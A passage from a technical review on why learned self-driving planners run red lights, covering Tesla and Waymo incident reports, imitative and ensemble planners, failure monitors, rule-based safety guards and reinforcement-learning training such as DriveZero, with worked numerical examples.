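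Crash reports could fill this gap, but companies can withhold parts of them. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) describes a July 2025 crash in New Jersey in which a Model 3 ran a stop sign and hit a car turning left. Local reports had not mentioned driver assistance. In its federal report, Tesla marked the system as "Verified Engaged" and said it had data from the car's crash recorder and remote data link, but it redacted three fields. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) questions how much the public can learn from records redacted this way.

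### Robotaxis that crossed on red

A robotaxi has no driver to share the blame, so its operator faces more pressure to explain a violation. In 2026 a dashboard camera filmed a Waymo car running a red light at a junction on Irving Boulevard in Dallas and making its way through moving traffic. Nobody was hurt, and the company was working on the issue, according to FOX 4's *Waymo robotaxi runs red light at busy Dallas intersection*.

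Waymo did give a cause in this case. The lawyer Witherite (2026), in an op-ed against testing such cars in Dallas, quotes the company's explanation that the signal was "heavily dimmed", which would mean the car misread the light. Only Waymo has the logs, and it does not appear to have published data to support this explanation, which places part of the fault with the city's equipment. Waymo says its software checks planned paths against traffic laws. If the explanation is right, that check has a weakness, because it can stop a car at a red light only when the software has recognised the light as red.

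An earlier case, from San Francisco in January 2024, would bear more directly on intentions that come from outside the car. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces Waymo's account to the regulator. The car stopped at a junction, then began to move forward while facing a red light. As it entered the junction, it detected a moped coming from the side and braked. The rider also braked, fell on the wet road and slid to a stop in front of the car, which was already stationary. The rider and the car did not touch, and Waymo reported no injuries.

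Commentators have blamed a mistaken instruction from a remote worker. The crash report confirms that the car moved on red, but it gives no cause and mentions no remote worker, so this explanation is unconfirmed. In a general description of remote help, quoted in a document on the Oregon Legislature's website, Waymo says that staff provide extra information when the software requests it. According to Waymo, the software "does not rely solely on" their input and stays in control of the car.

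If the commentators are right, the car followed the instruction despite the red light but still braked for the moped. That would be a real example of an outside instruction overriding a signal, but not of a rare route exposing a gap in the training data, because a wrong instruction can cause a violation even on the most familiar route. It would also matter whether the worker had only indicated a direction, which resembles giving a route, or had told the car that it was clear to go, which replaces the car's own judgement of the light.

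### The data an investigator would need

NHTSA's letter covers much of what an investigation of this question requires. A complete record of one violation would include:

- the route input at every planning step, with its source and the time of any change;
- the colour the software assigned to each visible signal, and the signal it matched to the car's lane;
- the planned path and speed, along with any alternatives the software rejected;
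- the software and map versions;
- the driver's or remote worker's inputs, since a person may have set the car moving.

With these records, Tesla or Waymo could replay the moment through the same software version under another route, much as Wu and colleagues did with NAVSIM scenes. This is unusually easy if the car had stopped first, because its plans don't affect its surroundings while it stands still, so the recorded images remain valid until it sets off. An open-loop test is therefore enough to show whether the car would keep waiting under the new route. The light for that route must also be red, because otherwise driving off could be correct. If the network keeps a memory of earlier moments, the investigators also need to change the route from the start of the replay.

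A single replay can't show how often the route causes a violation. To estimate that, investigators would have to compare violations with ordinary stops at red lights. In a hypothetical example, 12 of 40 violations happen on routes that recorded drivers rarely took from that lane, compared with 50 of 1,000 ordinary stops. The ratio of violations to ordinary stops would then be about eight times as high on the unusual routes (12/50 against 28/950). Unusual routes may also lead through junctions with confusing lights, so the comparison should use violations and stops from the same junctions.

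## Planners that can reject a goal

An investigation starts only after a car has run the light. A guard active during the drive could keep the car behind the line, even if the training data never included this route at a red light. Penalties in training and SafeDriveVLA's compliance modes both aim to make the network itself hold the car at a red light. The planners and guards below evaluate a path separately from its goal, so they can reject a goal that can be reached only by an unsafe path.

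### Keeping the goal out of the network

Rhinehart, McAllister and Levine (2018), in *Deep Imitative Models for Flexible Inference, Planning, and Control*, trained a network on 25 hours of driving by CARLA's autopilot program without giving it any goals. The network receives a lidar scan, the car's recent positions and the state of the traffic light. For any path over the next four seconds, it calculates q(path | scene), which measures how likely the expert would be to drive that path. The planner then searches for the path that maximises

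log q(path | scene) + log p(goal | path)

The first term rewards paths that resemble expert driving, and the second rewards paths that reach the goal. Engineers write the second term as a formula after training, so they don't need recordings of anyone pursuing the goal.

Unlike a route-conditioned model, this network never receives an unfamiliar pair of scene and goal. It also has more recordings to learn from. Of the invented fleet's 10,000 recorded approaches to a junction, only 40 showed a left-turning driver at a red light, but this network would learn that cars wait from all 4,000 approaches at a red light. Training also lowers the scores of paths nobody drove, because the probabilities of all paths in a scene must add up to one.

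The planner can still run a red light if the goal is weighted too heavily. Suppose a car is waiting at the line and its only goal lies straight ahead, beyond the junction. The network gives waiting a log score of 104 and driving 20 m into the junction a log score of 84. The first figure is about the average Rhinehart and colleagues measured for the plans their system chose. (A log score can be positive because q is a density.) The goal term subtracts d²/(2σ²) from each path's score, where d is the distance in metres from the end of the path to the goal, and σ is a tolerance that the engineers set.

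| Distance to goal | Tolerance σ | Total for waiting | Total for driving 20 m | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 5 m | 104 − 8 = 96 | 84 − 0 = 84 | Waits |
| 20 m | 2 m | 104 − 50 = 54 | 84 − 0 = 84 | Runs the light |
| 40 m | 5 m | 104 − 32 = 72 | 84 − 8 = 76 | Runs the light |

The network's penalty for running the red light is the same in every row, but a tighter tolerance or a more distant goal is enough to outweigh it. Even in the top row, creeping 2 m over the line would improve the goal term by 1.5, so the car would creep unless the network scored that path at least 1.5 lower than waiting.

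### Red lights and misplaced goals in CARLA

Rhinehart and colleagues tested several goal terms in the training town and in a second town. The strict versions required the path to end on a point on the route or inside a narrow strip along it. The soft version only rewarded ending near one of 20 points spaced 2 m apart, so the car could usually stop close to one of them. In some tests, a simple program also removed every route point more than 5 m away when the light was red, and every point closer than 5 m when it was green. The table gives results in traffic, first for the training town and then for the second town.

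| Goal term | Trips completed without a collision | Red-light violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| On a route point | 92%, 84% | 26%, 35% |
| In a strip along the route | 84%, 88% | 56%, 54% |
| Soft | 92%, 100% | 6.3%, 12% |
| In a strip, points filtered by the light | 92%, 92% | 2.8%, 4.0% |
| Soft, points filtered by the light | 100%, 92% | 1.7%, 0.0% |

The soft version ran far fewer lights than the strict ones, as the worked example would suggest, but the versions differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the goal's weight. The paper describes the effect of the filter as small, but with the strip, the filter cut violations from 56% to 2.8%. The low rate in that case came mostly from the filter's hand-written rule about traffic lights.

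These results are now mainly of historical interest. The simulator told the network the true colour of the light, which removed the problem of recognising it. (Codevilla and colleagues' command-conditioned network, which had to find the light in a camera image, had violation rates of 83% and 82% in the same two towns without other traffic.)

The researchers also gave the soft version bad goals, in ten trips per town. When every route point was on the wrong side of the road, and the tolerance was increased to compensate, the car completed all its trips in the training town and 70% in the second town. It spent 0.34% of its time in the wrong lane in the training town and 3.16% in the second. When half the points were displaced at random, typically by several metres, it completed 70% of trips in the training town and 50% in the second. Some failures occurred when a displaced point landed on another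 street at a junction. Driving into that street is normal, so the network would not be expected to give it a low score. None of these tests placed the only goal beyond a red light.

A planner can also use the same scores to reject a goal outright. Rhinehart and colleagues set a minimum total score for a plan and tested it on 1,650 recorded scenes. It rejected 97.5% of plans to points off the road, but also 10.6% of plans to places where the expert had gone and 26.2% of plans to ordinary route points 20 m ahead. A car that rejected ordinary route points this often would need a fallback.

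*PRECOG* (Rhinehart, McAllister and colleagues, 2019) extended the objective to several interacting road users by averaging over the ways the others might react. The paper used the extended objective to improve predictions, not to drive a car.

### Asking several networks

All of this relies on q being right. In an unfamiliar scene, a single network can give a high score to a path that ends in a crash. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) therefore trained several networks, each on a random resample of the same recordings, and had all of them score every plan. They called the method Robust Imitative Planning (RIP).

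Suppose three networks give waiting the scores 90, 88 and 91, and give driving on 100, 98 and 60. A planner that used only the first network would drive on. One version of RIP uses the lowest score for each plan, which is 88 for waiting and 60 for driving on, so the car waits. Another version uses the average, which is 89.7 for waiting and 86 for driving on, so the car also waits. RIP also treats a high variance among the scores as a sign of an unfamiliar scene. Here the variance is about 1.6 for waiting and 339 for driving on.

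Filos and colleagues trained the networks in one CARLA town and tested them on road layouts not found there. The table gives the share of trips that reached the destination without an infraction.

| | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-conditioned network | 65.7% | 60.0% | 20.0% |
| Deep Imitative Models | 74.3% | 70.0% | 20.0% |
| Several networks, highest score | 68.6% | 75.0% | 6.0% |
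| RIP, average score | 84.3% | 97.5% | 38.0% |
| RIP, lowest score | 87.1% | 87.5% | 42.0% |

The third row is a control that has as many networks as RIP but relies on the most optimistic one. It did worse than a single network at roundabouts, so the gain comes from being cautious when the networks disagree, not simply from having more of them. Even the best version still failed on 58% of roundabout trips.

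The researchers then checked the warning signal four seconds before each of 50 crashes per method. RIP's variance was a useful predictor of a crash, but a single network's score was not. In a variant called AdaRIP, high variance triggers a request for an expert to take over, and the networks learn from what the expert does. Success rates rose with the number of these demonstrations. A supervised car has a person on hand who can take over, but a robotaxi would need a remote worker or a safe default such as waiting.

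RIP's tests used unfamiliar roads, but none paired a familiar junction with an unfamiliar route. Its networks don't receive the goal, so their disagreement reflects how unusual a plan is in the scene. They might well disagree about a left turn through a red light, but the experiments don't show whether they would.

### How networks can agree and be wrong

Networks trained on the same recordings can learn the same mistake. If ten route-conditioned networks all treated "turn left" as a signal to go, they would all propose the same violation at a red light, and their disagreement would be close to zero. Networks that ignore their command produce the same spread of outputs for every command, so the spread also can't show that a command is unusual.

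This problem also arises with neural networks that stand in for engineering simulations. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) warns that networks that settle on similar solutions report little uncertainty even when their shared prediction is inaccurate. It recommends testing whether the networks respond differently to unfamiliar inputs.

Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, ran such a test with a simulated robot that pushes a T-shaped block. Three networks predicted what the robot's camera would show next. On a slippery floor, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its usual value, but disagreement among the networks fell to 0.77 times its usual value. An alarm based on disagreement went off in 2% of these runs, below its 5% false-alarm rate. A change in the lighting, which had no effect on the block, raised disagreement more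 than any change in friction did.

Khan and Šiljak's explanation is that the networks had learned to follow the robot's own movement and ignore how the block responded to a push. None of them represented what had changed, so their predictions did not disagree about it. Khan and Šiljak doubt that a more varied set of networks would help. Comparing each prediction with the next real image did reveal the slippery floor. For a car at a red light, that comparison comes too late, because the car has to move before there is anything to compare.

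The experiment tested only three networks on a robot arm task, so it doesn't establish how often driving networks fail this way. But it gives a good reason not to treat agreement as evidence of safety.

### Detecting an unfamiliar pair of scene and route

A monitor can also be a separate, smaller network trained to predict when the planner will be wrong. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) compared two such monitors for the planner VAD. One received 512 of the planner's internal values, while the other received 24 numbers that any outside program could read, covering the driving command, the car's motion and the planned path. Both had to identify plans that were on average more than 2 m from the recorded path.

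The internal monitor scored 0.868 and the external one 0.924 (guessing would score 0.5). Adding the internal values to the external monitor did not clearly improve it. The same was true when the researchers defined failure by closeness to other road users or contact with the road's edge. These results are encouraging for anyone adding a monitor to a planner whose internal values they cannot read, and they suggest that the monitor should receive the command.

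The monitor's results are weaker evidence about novel routes, because failure was measured mainly by distance from the recorded path, and a novel route has no recorded path. The monitor also learns from past failures, which are scarce for such routes. Advani and colleagues tested a method that needs no examples of failure on a different network, one that draws lane maps. The method measures how unusual the network's internal values are. Unfamiliar scenes overlap only partly with wrong answers, and the method scored at most 0.729, compared with 0.825 for a monitor trained on the network's output and past errors.

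A fleet operator could also directly count how many recorded drivers at each junction took the planned route from the car's lane while the signal was in its current state, and flag the plan if the number was very low. This check can miss rare situations if its categories are too broad, because a combination of route, lane and signal state that is common overall may be rare when pedestrians are present or it is raining.

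Whatever the method, most alarms will probably be false. Suppose one junction in 1,000 has a dangerous unfamiliar pair, and the monitor catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of ordinary junctions. Over 1,000 junctions it would raise about 51 alarms, of which only about one would be justified. Braking hard at each alarm would itself be dangerous, so the response has to be mild.

### A rule that vetoes the plan

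A rule against crossing on red doesn't need to know whether the route is unusual. Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SafetyNet*, put such a rule behind a learned planner at Woven Planet, a Toyota company. The planner had trained on 300 hours of human driving and received the route as an input. Before the car followed a path, a separate layer checked three things:

- whether the car could physically drive it;
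- whether it broke a traffic rule, for example by running a red light or a stop sign;
- whether it came too close to the predicted position of another road user.

If the path failed any check, the layer generated simple alternatives along the lane, such as keeping a steady speed or making an emergency stop. It discarded those that also failed and chose the remaining one closest to the original path.

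In simulation, the layer had the following effect.

| Events per 1,000 miles | Planner alone | With the rule layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Driving much slower than the human | 213.9 | 277.0 |

Vitelli and colleagues show one case in which the layer stopped the planner from running a red light, but they don't count such cases. The layer most often vetoed paths that left the road or touched another vehicle. The team then drove more than 150 miles in San Francisco with safety drivers on board, and the layer was in control about 7.9% of the time. That figure includes both necessary and unnecessary interventions.

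The idea is still current. Bronstein and colleagues suggested a year later that motion planning might eventually mean checking a model's paths instead of generating new ones. Waymo says the model in its cars also produces an explicit description of objects and roads, which the checking layer can test a path against.

A published example from August 2026 shows how such a rule can work. Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, added five rules to TransFuser v6 without retraining it. At a red light, the guard calculates the highest speed from which the car can still stop:

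v = √(2·a·d)

where a is the braking rate and d is the distance to the stop line, less a safety margin. With braking at 4 m/s² and 10 m left, v is 8.9 m/s, or 32 km/h, and a faster car has to slow down. At the line, d is zero, so v is zero too, and the guard blocks the accelerator. The target point could still affect the network's plan, but a car standing at a correctly recognised red light could not pull away.

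### What the rule has to know

To apply this rule, the software must identify the signal that governs the car's lane, that signal's colour, and the position of the stop line. An error in any of these can make the rule fail. For example, matching the wrong signal to the lane can let the car run a red light, or hold it at a green one with traffic approaching from behind.

The guard on TransFuser v6 relies on the model's own reading of the light, so it can help when a route overrides a correctly recognised signal but offers little protection when the model misreads the signal. A second, independent way of recognising lights would make the guard and the model less likely to share an error.

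*Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) describes a check that receives a list of stated facts about the scene and removes any of the planner's 32 paths that conflict with them, for example by leaving too little space before a red light's stop line. The paper acknowledges that the check does this whether the stated facts are right or wrong. *AutoAgent0* (2026) avoids this problem in its tests because its rules read the scene from the simulator and a detailed map, but a car on the road cannot get the colour of a light this way.

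Developers also have to decide how sure the software must be that a light is red. The guard on TransFuser v6 restricts the car only partly when confidence is low, which makes false alarms less abrupt but could let a car roll past a dim red light. *InterFuserDVS* (2026) counts a light as red or yellow if the network's probability for those colors is above a fixed threshold of 0.7. To keep false readings from stranding the car, it forces the car across after 50 seconds. Some real red lights last longer than that, and at those lights the rule would cause a violation.

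### The cost in needless stops

In SafetyNet's simulations, the rule layer increased overly slow driving by 29.5%. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues measured the downside more directly by running TransFuser v6 on 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair used the same road and the same kind of hazard, but one route had objects or layouts unlike those in the training data.

| | Familiar scenes | Unfamiliar scenes |
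|---|---|---|
| Routes completed cleanly | 93.3% → 92.3% | 70.7% → 81.3% |
| Driving score | 90.2 → 86.7 | 79.5 → 80.0 |

The guard helped mainly in scenes that were unfamiliar to the network. Collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%, but penalties for driving too slowly rose from 72.3% to 92.0%, and more cars ran out of time. These delays cancelled out most of the benefit from fewer collisions, so the driving score in those scenes hardly changed. Five rules were active at once, so the results don't show what the red-light rule contributed. The scenes were also unfamiliar because of the objects in them, not the routes.

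On Bench2Drive, the guard reduced the share of routes TransFuser v6 completed from 99.0% to 94.8%. A developer who judged the guard only on familiar routes would probably remove it.

Some of the delay occurs because the guard on TransFuser v6 can brake and limit steering but can't propose another path after it vetoes one. When the network planned to drive in the oncoming lane, the guard stopped the car, which stayed there until time ran out. *Mosaic* (2026) has a learned planner and a rule-based one, and if one plan fails its collision check, the system tries the next best and records the reason. When *Argus* (2025) detects a hazard, it takes over from the driving model, generates a new local path and limits the speed so that the car can stop for a signal. It returns control afterwards.

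### Changing the route

A car routed left at an ordinary red light should wait. A new route makes sense when waiting won't help, for example if the car is in the wrong lane. It also makes sense when a monitor flags the combination of scene and route as unfamiliar. Most of those flags would be false alarms, so a short detour is a better response than an emergency stop.

The tools for rejecting a goal already exist. The route search that Bronstein and colleagues used often finds several routes from the same position, so it could offer the next fastest one if the planner rejected the first. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle on an otherwise clear road. The lanes look drivable, but Waymo's vision-language model can send a signal that prompts the car to take another route or turn around. Waymo gives no figures on how often this happens or how well it works, and the example concerns a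 danger on the road, not a gap in the training data.

A veto can lead to a new route only if it reaches the route planner. *SafePlanner* (2026), a study of faults in driving software, describes a car that started in lane 4 and had to reach lane 1. A feasibility check ruled out the move into lane 3, but the software did not report the failure, and the car never reached its destination. If a similar failure went unreported at a junction, a learned model could keep receiving the same target at every planning step, even though it couldn't reach that target lawfully.

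If the navigation system switches from "left" to "right" while the car is waiting at a red light, the new route may be as unfamiliar in that scene as the old one. The car should therefore stay behind the stop line until the rule check has approved a path for the new route.

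## Training directly against red-light violations

A rule check can hold a car behind the stop line, but the network it supervises may still plan to drive on. Developers can also train the network itself to wait by giving it more examples of drivers stopping at red, making it predict the signal's state, or penalising it when it runs a red light in simulation. Some of these methods have clearly lowered violation rates, but the published tests don't show how the trained models behave at red lights on rare routes.

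### Early tests in CARLA

The first conditional imitation network could not learn to stop at red lights because the human driver it learned from drove through them. In 2019, Codevilla and colleagues trained newer networks on driving by a program that obeyed the lights, and tested them on the NoCrash benchmark. A NoCrash trip fails only if the car has a serious collision or runs out of time, so a car can run every red light and still succeed. The researchers counted red-light violations separately, on empty roads.

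| Lights crossed on red | Training town and weather | New town and weather |
|---|---|---|
| Original network, no stops in its data | 83% | 82% |
| Same design, data with stops | 71% | 81% |
| CILRS, 10 hours of data | 47% | 64% |
| CILRS, 100 hours of data | 27% | 78% |

Examples of stopping helped the original design little. CILRS, a larger network that also predicts the car's speed, learned more from them. When trained on 100 hours of data instead of 10, it ran fewer red lights in the training town but more in the new one. It also got stuck more often there, and 42% of its trips on empty roads ran out of time, compared with 4% for the 10-hour version. The extra data therefore didn't simply make it more or less cautious.

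*SAM* (2019) added information about why a driver should stop to the training data. For each training image, the simulator supplied three numbers between 0 and 1, called stop intentions, that measured how urgently the car had to brake for a vehicle, a pedestrian and a red light. One network learned to drive from these numbers and a labelled version of the image. A second network received only the plain image, the car's speed and the command, and learned both to drive and to reproduce the first network's internal values.

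The second network avoided running the light 87% of the time, compared with 42% for CILRS. Both figures are averages over four combinations of town and weather. SAM's success rate was 97% in the training conditions but only 73% in the new town with new weather.

The paper also introduced a stricter benchmark, Traffic-school, in which a trip fails if the car runs a red light or leaves its lane. SAM completed 47% of these trips and CILRS 6%. On empty roads in the new town and weather, SAM succeeded in 83% of trips under the NoCrash rules but 15% under Traffic-school's, so roughly four in five of its NoCrash successes there must have included a red-light or lane violation.

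Neither paper reports violation rates separately for each command, so the averages don't show whether the car was more likely to run a light when told to "turn left" than when told to "go straight". The new town tests the model on unfamiliar streets, but a car that runs a light there may have misread the scene.

### Extra weight for rare moments

In *RedLight-VLA*, Sai Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues at Qualcomm (2026) took a related approach with recordings of real driving. They started from a vision-language-action model that learns by behaviour cloning and receives the route along with front-camera images. Hard braking occurs in about 1.5% of their frames and starting from rest in about 2.8%, so neither affects the average training loss much.

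Their first change gives such frames more weight. Simple rules assign each frame a weight between 1 and 15 based on the recorded driver's next five seconds. For example, a frame gets extra weight if the car brakes harder than 3 m/s² or pulls away from a standstill. The training program then rescales the weights so that they average 1. Suppose 2 of 100 frames have a weight of 10 and the others a weight of 1. The two frames then make up 20/118, or 17%, of the total weight instead of 2%.

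These rules don't quite fit a car waiting at a red light. If the car stands still for the full five seconds, its frame gets no extra weight because the driver neither brakes nor starts. If the light changes after three seconds and the driver pulls away, the frame gets extra weight even though the image still shows red. In principle, this could strengthen the association between a red light and setting off. Sai Sudhakar and colleagues suggest emphasising starts under green as a next step, mainly to reduce needless stops, but this might help here too.

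The second change makes the model also predict whether a traffic light applies to the car, whether the light is red or green, and where the nearest stop line is. The car's existing perception software supplies the correct answers, so nobody has to label the images by hand. The model makes these predictions from a part of its internal representation that the path-planning network can also use.

| | Plan crosses the line at red | Plan stops needlessly at green | Speed error at the line |
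|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.3% | 3.2% | 0.816 m/s |
| Extra predictions | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.773 m/s |
| Extra predictions and weights | 6.8% | 3.9% | 0.712 m/s |

The top-left figure means that in 7.3% of the relevant frames, the planned path crossed the stop line although the recorded driver stayed behind it. The improvement is small, and the researchers give no margins of error. Adding the weights reduced the speed error but made no difference to this improvement. Needless stops at green rose by more percentage points than crossings at red fell, so part of the improvement may come from a general tendency to stop.

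All of these tests are open-loop. A car replans several times a second, so a later plan can correct one that crosses the line, or a series of slightly wrong plans can take the car over it. The 6.8% is therefore not the share of red lights the car would run. A closed-loop test would need new camera images for every position off the recorded path.

Sai Sudhakar and colleagues did not test novel routes, and they acknowledge that the method can't produce behaviour missing from the recordings. A weight of 15 has no effect if there are no frames to apply it to. The extra predictions are more promising, because the model can learn to recognise a red light from every driver who waits at one, whatever their route. However, it can still plan a path over the stop line even when it correctly predicts that the light is red.

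Their first measure would suit a replay with a swapped route, like the one an investigator could run after a road incident, because it shows whether the new plan crosses the line.

### Adding a reward to imitation

Unlike extra weights or extra predictions, reinforcement learning doesn't need a recording of the right action. Engineers can place a simulated car at a red light, give it a route that nobody drove there, and penalize it if it crosses. Robust Type Conditioning also trains on intentions that don't match the recording, but it scores the result by how closely it resembles human driving.

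Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined the two kinds of learning, using over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. Their model maximises

E[Σ γᵗ·R] + λ·E[log π(a | s)]

where the first term is the total reward R that the model collects in simulation, with later rewards discounted by γ, and the second is the behaviour-cloning objective. The weight λ sets the balance. The reward contains only penalties for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road, with larger penalties for actually leaving it. Lu and colleagues expected imitation to guide the model where recordings were plentiful and the reward to take over where they were scarce.

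The table shows results after training on the hardest tenth of the scenes. A failure is a collision or a departure from the road.

| | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered, compared with the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Adversarial imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
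| Cloning and reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

In the hardest scenes, the combination had 38% fewer failures than adversarial imitation, the best method without a reward. Across all scenes, it did no better than adversarial imitation and covered less distance. This is good evidence for reinforcement learning in dangerous traffic, where the reward applies.

At an empty junction, the car gets the same reward for waiting at a red light as for driving through, so only the imitation term keeps it behind the line. If the route is rare at that light, the imitation term has few examples to work with, and the reward can't make up for the shortage. Lu and colleagues note that the model wasn't explicitly rewarded for obeying traffic rules and learned to obey them through imitation. When they examined failures in 80 sampled scenes, they found that running a red light caused one collision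 with the combined model and two with adversarial imitation. These numbers are too small to compare, and they leave out violations without a collision. The paper doesn't test novel routes, but it suggests adding traffic rules to the reward.

### DriveZero and the missing penalty

Some later planners, such as PlannerRFT, also use reinforcement learning to refine a model that first learned by imitation. Others, such as CaRL and GigaFlow, learn without human demonstrations. The newest of these is *DriveZero* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026), from the carmaker Xiaomi.

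DriveZero has a teacher model and a student model. The teacher receives the exact positions of other road users, a map, the traffic lights and two goal points. It starts with random behaviour and learns by driving in simulated versions of 922,703 recorded scenes from nuPlan, the dataset behind NAVSIM. The recordings supply the starting scenes and the goals, but the teacher never copies the human's driving. The student receives camera images and learns to reproduce the teacher's paths.

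On nuPlan's closed-loop tests, the teacher scored higher than a replay of the human driver in all six settings. The score covers collisions, staying on the road, driving direction, progress, speed and comfort, but not red lights. The result is therefore not evidence that the teacher handles red lights better than people do.

The teacher's training reward does not cover red-light violations either. It subtracts 1 for a collision and usually more for leaving the road. It adds 0.5 when the car first reaches a goal and a small amount at each step for good driving, judged by six measures such as comfort and lane position.

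Suppose the goal is across an empty junction, and the car can reach it in 5 seconds by running the light or 15 seconds by waiting. Each step takes a fifth of a second, and rewards lose 1% of their value per step. Reaching the goal is then worth 0.5 × 0.99²⁵ ≈ 0.39 if the car runs the light and 0.5 × 0.99⁷⁵ ≈ 0.24 if it waits. If the car drives equally well in both cases, running the light earns more. When there is cross traffic, the collision penalty can make waiting earn more, but then the car is waiting for the traffic rather than the signal.

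The goal points may add to the problem. In training they come from the recorded car's path over the next 20 seconds, so if the car stayed at a red light for all of that time, they are at or near the stop line. In use they come from the route, and for a stationary car they normally lie 30 m and 60 m ahead, beyond the line. This mismatch is much like the conditional type shift in Igl and colleagues' traffic-light example. The paper doesn't measure its effect on red-light violations.

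### What the red-light penalty changed

The researchers used a separate, smaller training setup to study traffic lights. They first compared teachers with and without the state of the signals as an input. Adding this input raised the score in all six settings, by 0.3 to 1.9 points. Because the score doesn't count red-light violations, the gain must have come from other parts of driving, perhaps from predicting when cross traffic would move. The paper doesn't give violation rates for this comparison.

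When a teacher that already received the signals was also trained with an objective against running red lights, its violation rate fell from 3.88% to 2.03%, but its score fell in every setting.

| nuPlan test set | Score with replayed traffic | Score with reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Val14 | 94.29 → 93.08 | 93.19 → 91.35 |
| Test14-hard | 84.85 → 81.71 | 85.65 → 82.96 |
| Test14-random | 93.79 → 92.36 | 93.09 → 91.79 |

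The missing traffic-light term explains why the teacher got no credit for obeying more lights, but not why it lost points. Waiting reduces progress, which probably accounts for some of the loss. But the largest drop was 3.14 points, while the violation rate fell by only 1.85 percentage points. Assuming a similar violation rate in each test set, the scenes with an avoided violation could explain at most 1.85 points, even if the score in each fell from 100 to 0. The objective probably also changed how the teacher drove in other scenes, for example by making it hesitate at green lights.

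The violation rate counts only scenes where the recorded human did not run a red light. Like the waiver in NAVSIM's second version, this rule screens out faulty signal labels but can hide real violations, for example in scenes where the human lawfully turned right on red.

The teacher with the high nuPlan scores was not trained with this objective. *DriveZero* reports that teacher's traffic-light violations only as a diagnostic and does not include them in the reward. A developer who chose between the two versions by nuPlan score alone would choose the one that runs more red lights.

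### Changed goals without a red-light count

*DriveZero* trains on routes that the recorded driver did not take. Because the teacher accepts any goal, the researchers can change the route in a recorded scene and have the teacher drive it. The student then learns from the new command and the new path. Wu and colleagues similarly added alternative commands to NAVSIM, but in *DriveZero* the trained teacher supplies the path.

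On NAVSIM's original test, a student that learned from human paths scored 93.92, and one that learned from the teacher's paths on the recorded routes scored 93.61. Adding changed goals to the second student's training raised its score to 94.41. The test used the recorded routes, so the result shows that varied training improved ordinary driving, but it doesn't show whether the student could follow an unusual route.

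The student can be no more careful at a red light than its teacher. If the new command is "turn left" and the junction is empty, the teacher's reward does not favour waiting for the signal. The student also learns to score its own candidate paths, but none of the six measures it uses covers traffic lights. The changed goals, which ought to prevent red-light violations, could therefore fill the gap in the data with examples of them.

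NAVSIM's second version does check traffic-light compliance, and the student complied in 99.8% of the original scenes and 98.6% of the artificial ones. The other planners in the comparison scored between 97.6% and 99.2% on the artificial scenes, so learning without human demonstrations did not noticeably harm compliance. But these figures also come from recorded routes, and the paper reports no violation rate for changed goals.

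### Why a lower average can leave the rare case unchanged

An average violation rate depends mostly on common situations. In the invented fleet described earlier, one in 100 drivers at a red light (40 of 4,000) wanted to turn left. Suppose a test has 10,000 red lights with the same proportions. The table shows how the average could fall exactly as it did for DriveZero's teacher.

| | Violations on 9,900 common routes | Violations on 100 rare routes | Average |
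|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 338 | 50 | 3.88% |
| After, rare case unchanged | 153 | 50 | 2.03% |
| After, rare case worse | 123 | 80 | 2.03% |

On rare routes, the car still runs half the red lights in the middle row and 80% in the bottom row, but the average is the same. A method that removed all 50 violations on rare routes and changed nothing else would lower the average by only half a percentage point.

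A higher benchmark score wouldn't show whether the model stops at red lights on the rare route, because ordinary test sets contain too few of these cases. Val14 has 1,118 scenes. Even if every scene had a red light, only about 11 would have the rare route at the same proportions. If the car waited in all 11, its true violation rate on such routes could still be as high as 24%, at the 95% confidence level.

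Training has the same imbalance. A penalty for crossing on red affects the model only in situations it encounters in training. If the simulator always assigns the recorded route, the model will rarely encounter a red light with an unusual route, and the penalty will mostly improve its behaviour on common routes. The improvement may still generalise to rare routes, which is plausible because the right response is the same, but this needs testing.

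The Xiaomi researchers could run a direct test with methods they already have. They trained one teacher with an objective against running red lights and used another to drive changed routes. They could train a single teacher with both the objective and changed routes, place it at recorded red lights, and assign it each feasible route whose signal is known to be red. They would then need to count violations separately for common and rare routes, and also count needless stops at green lights.
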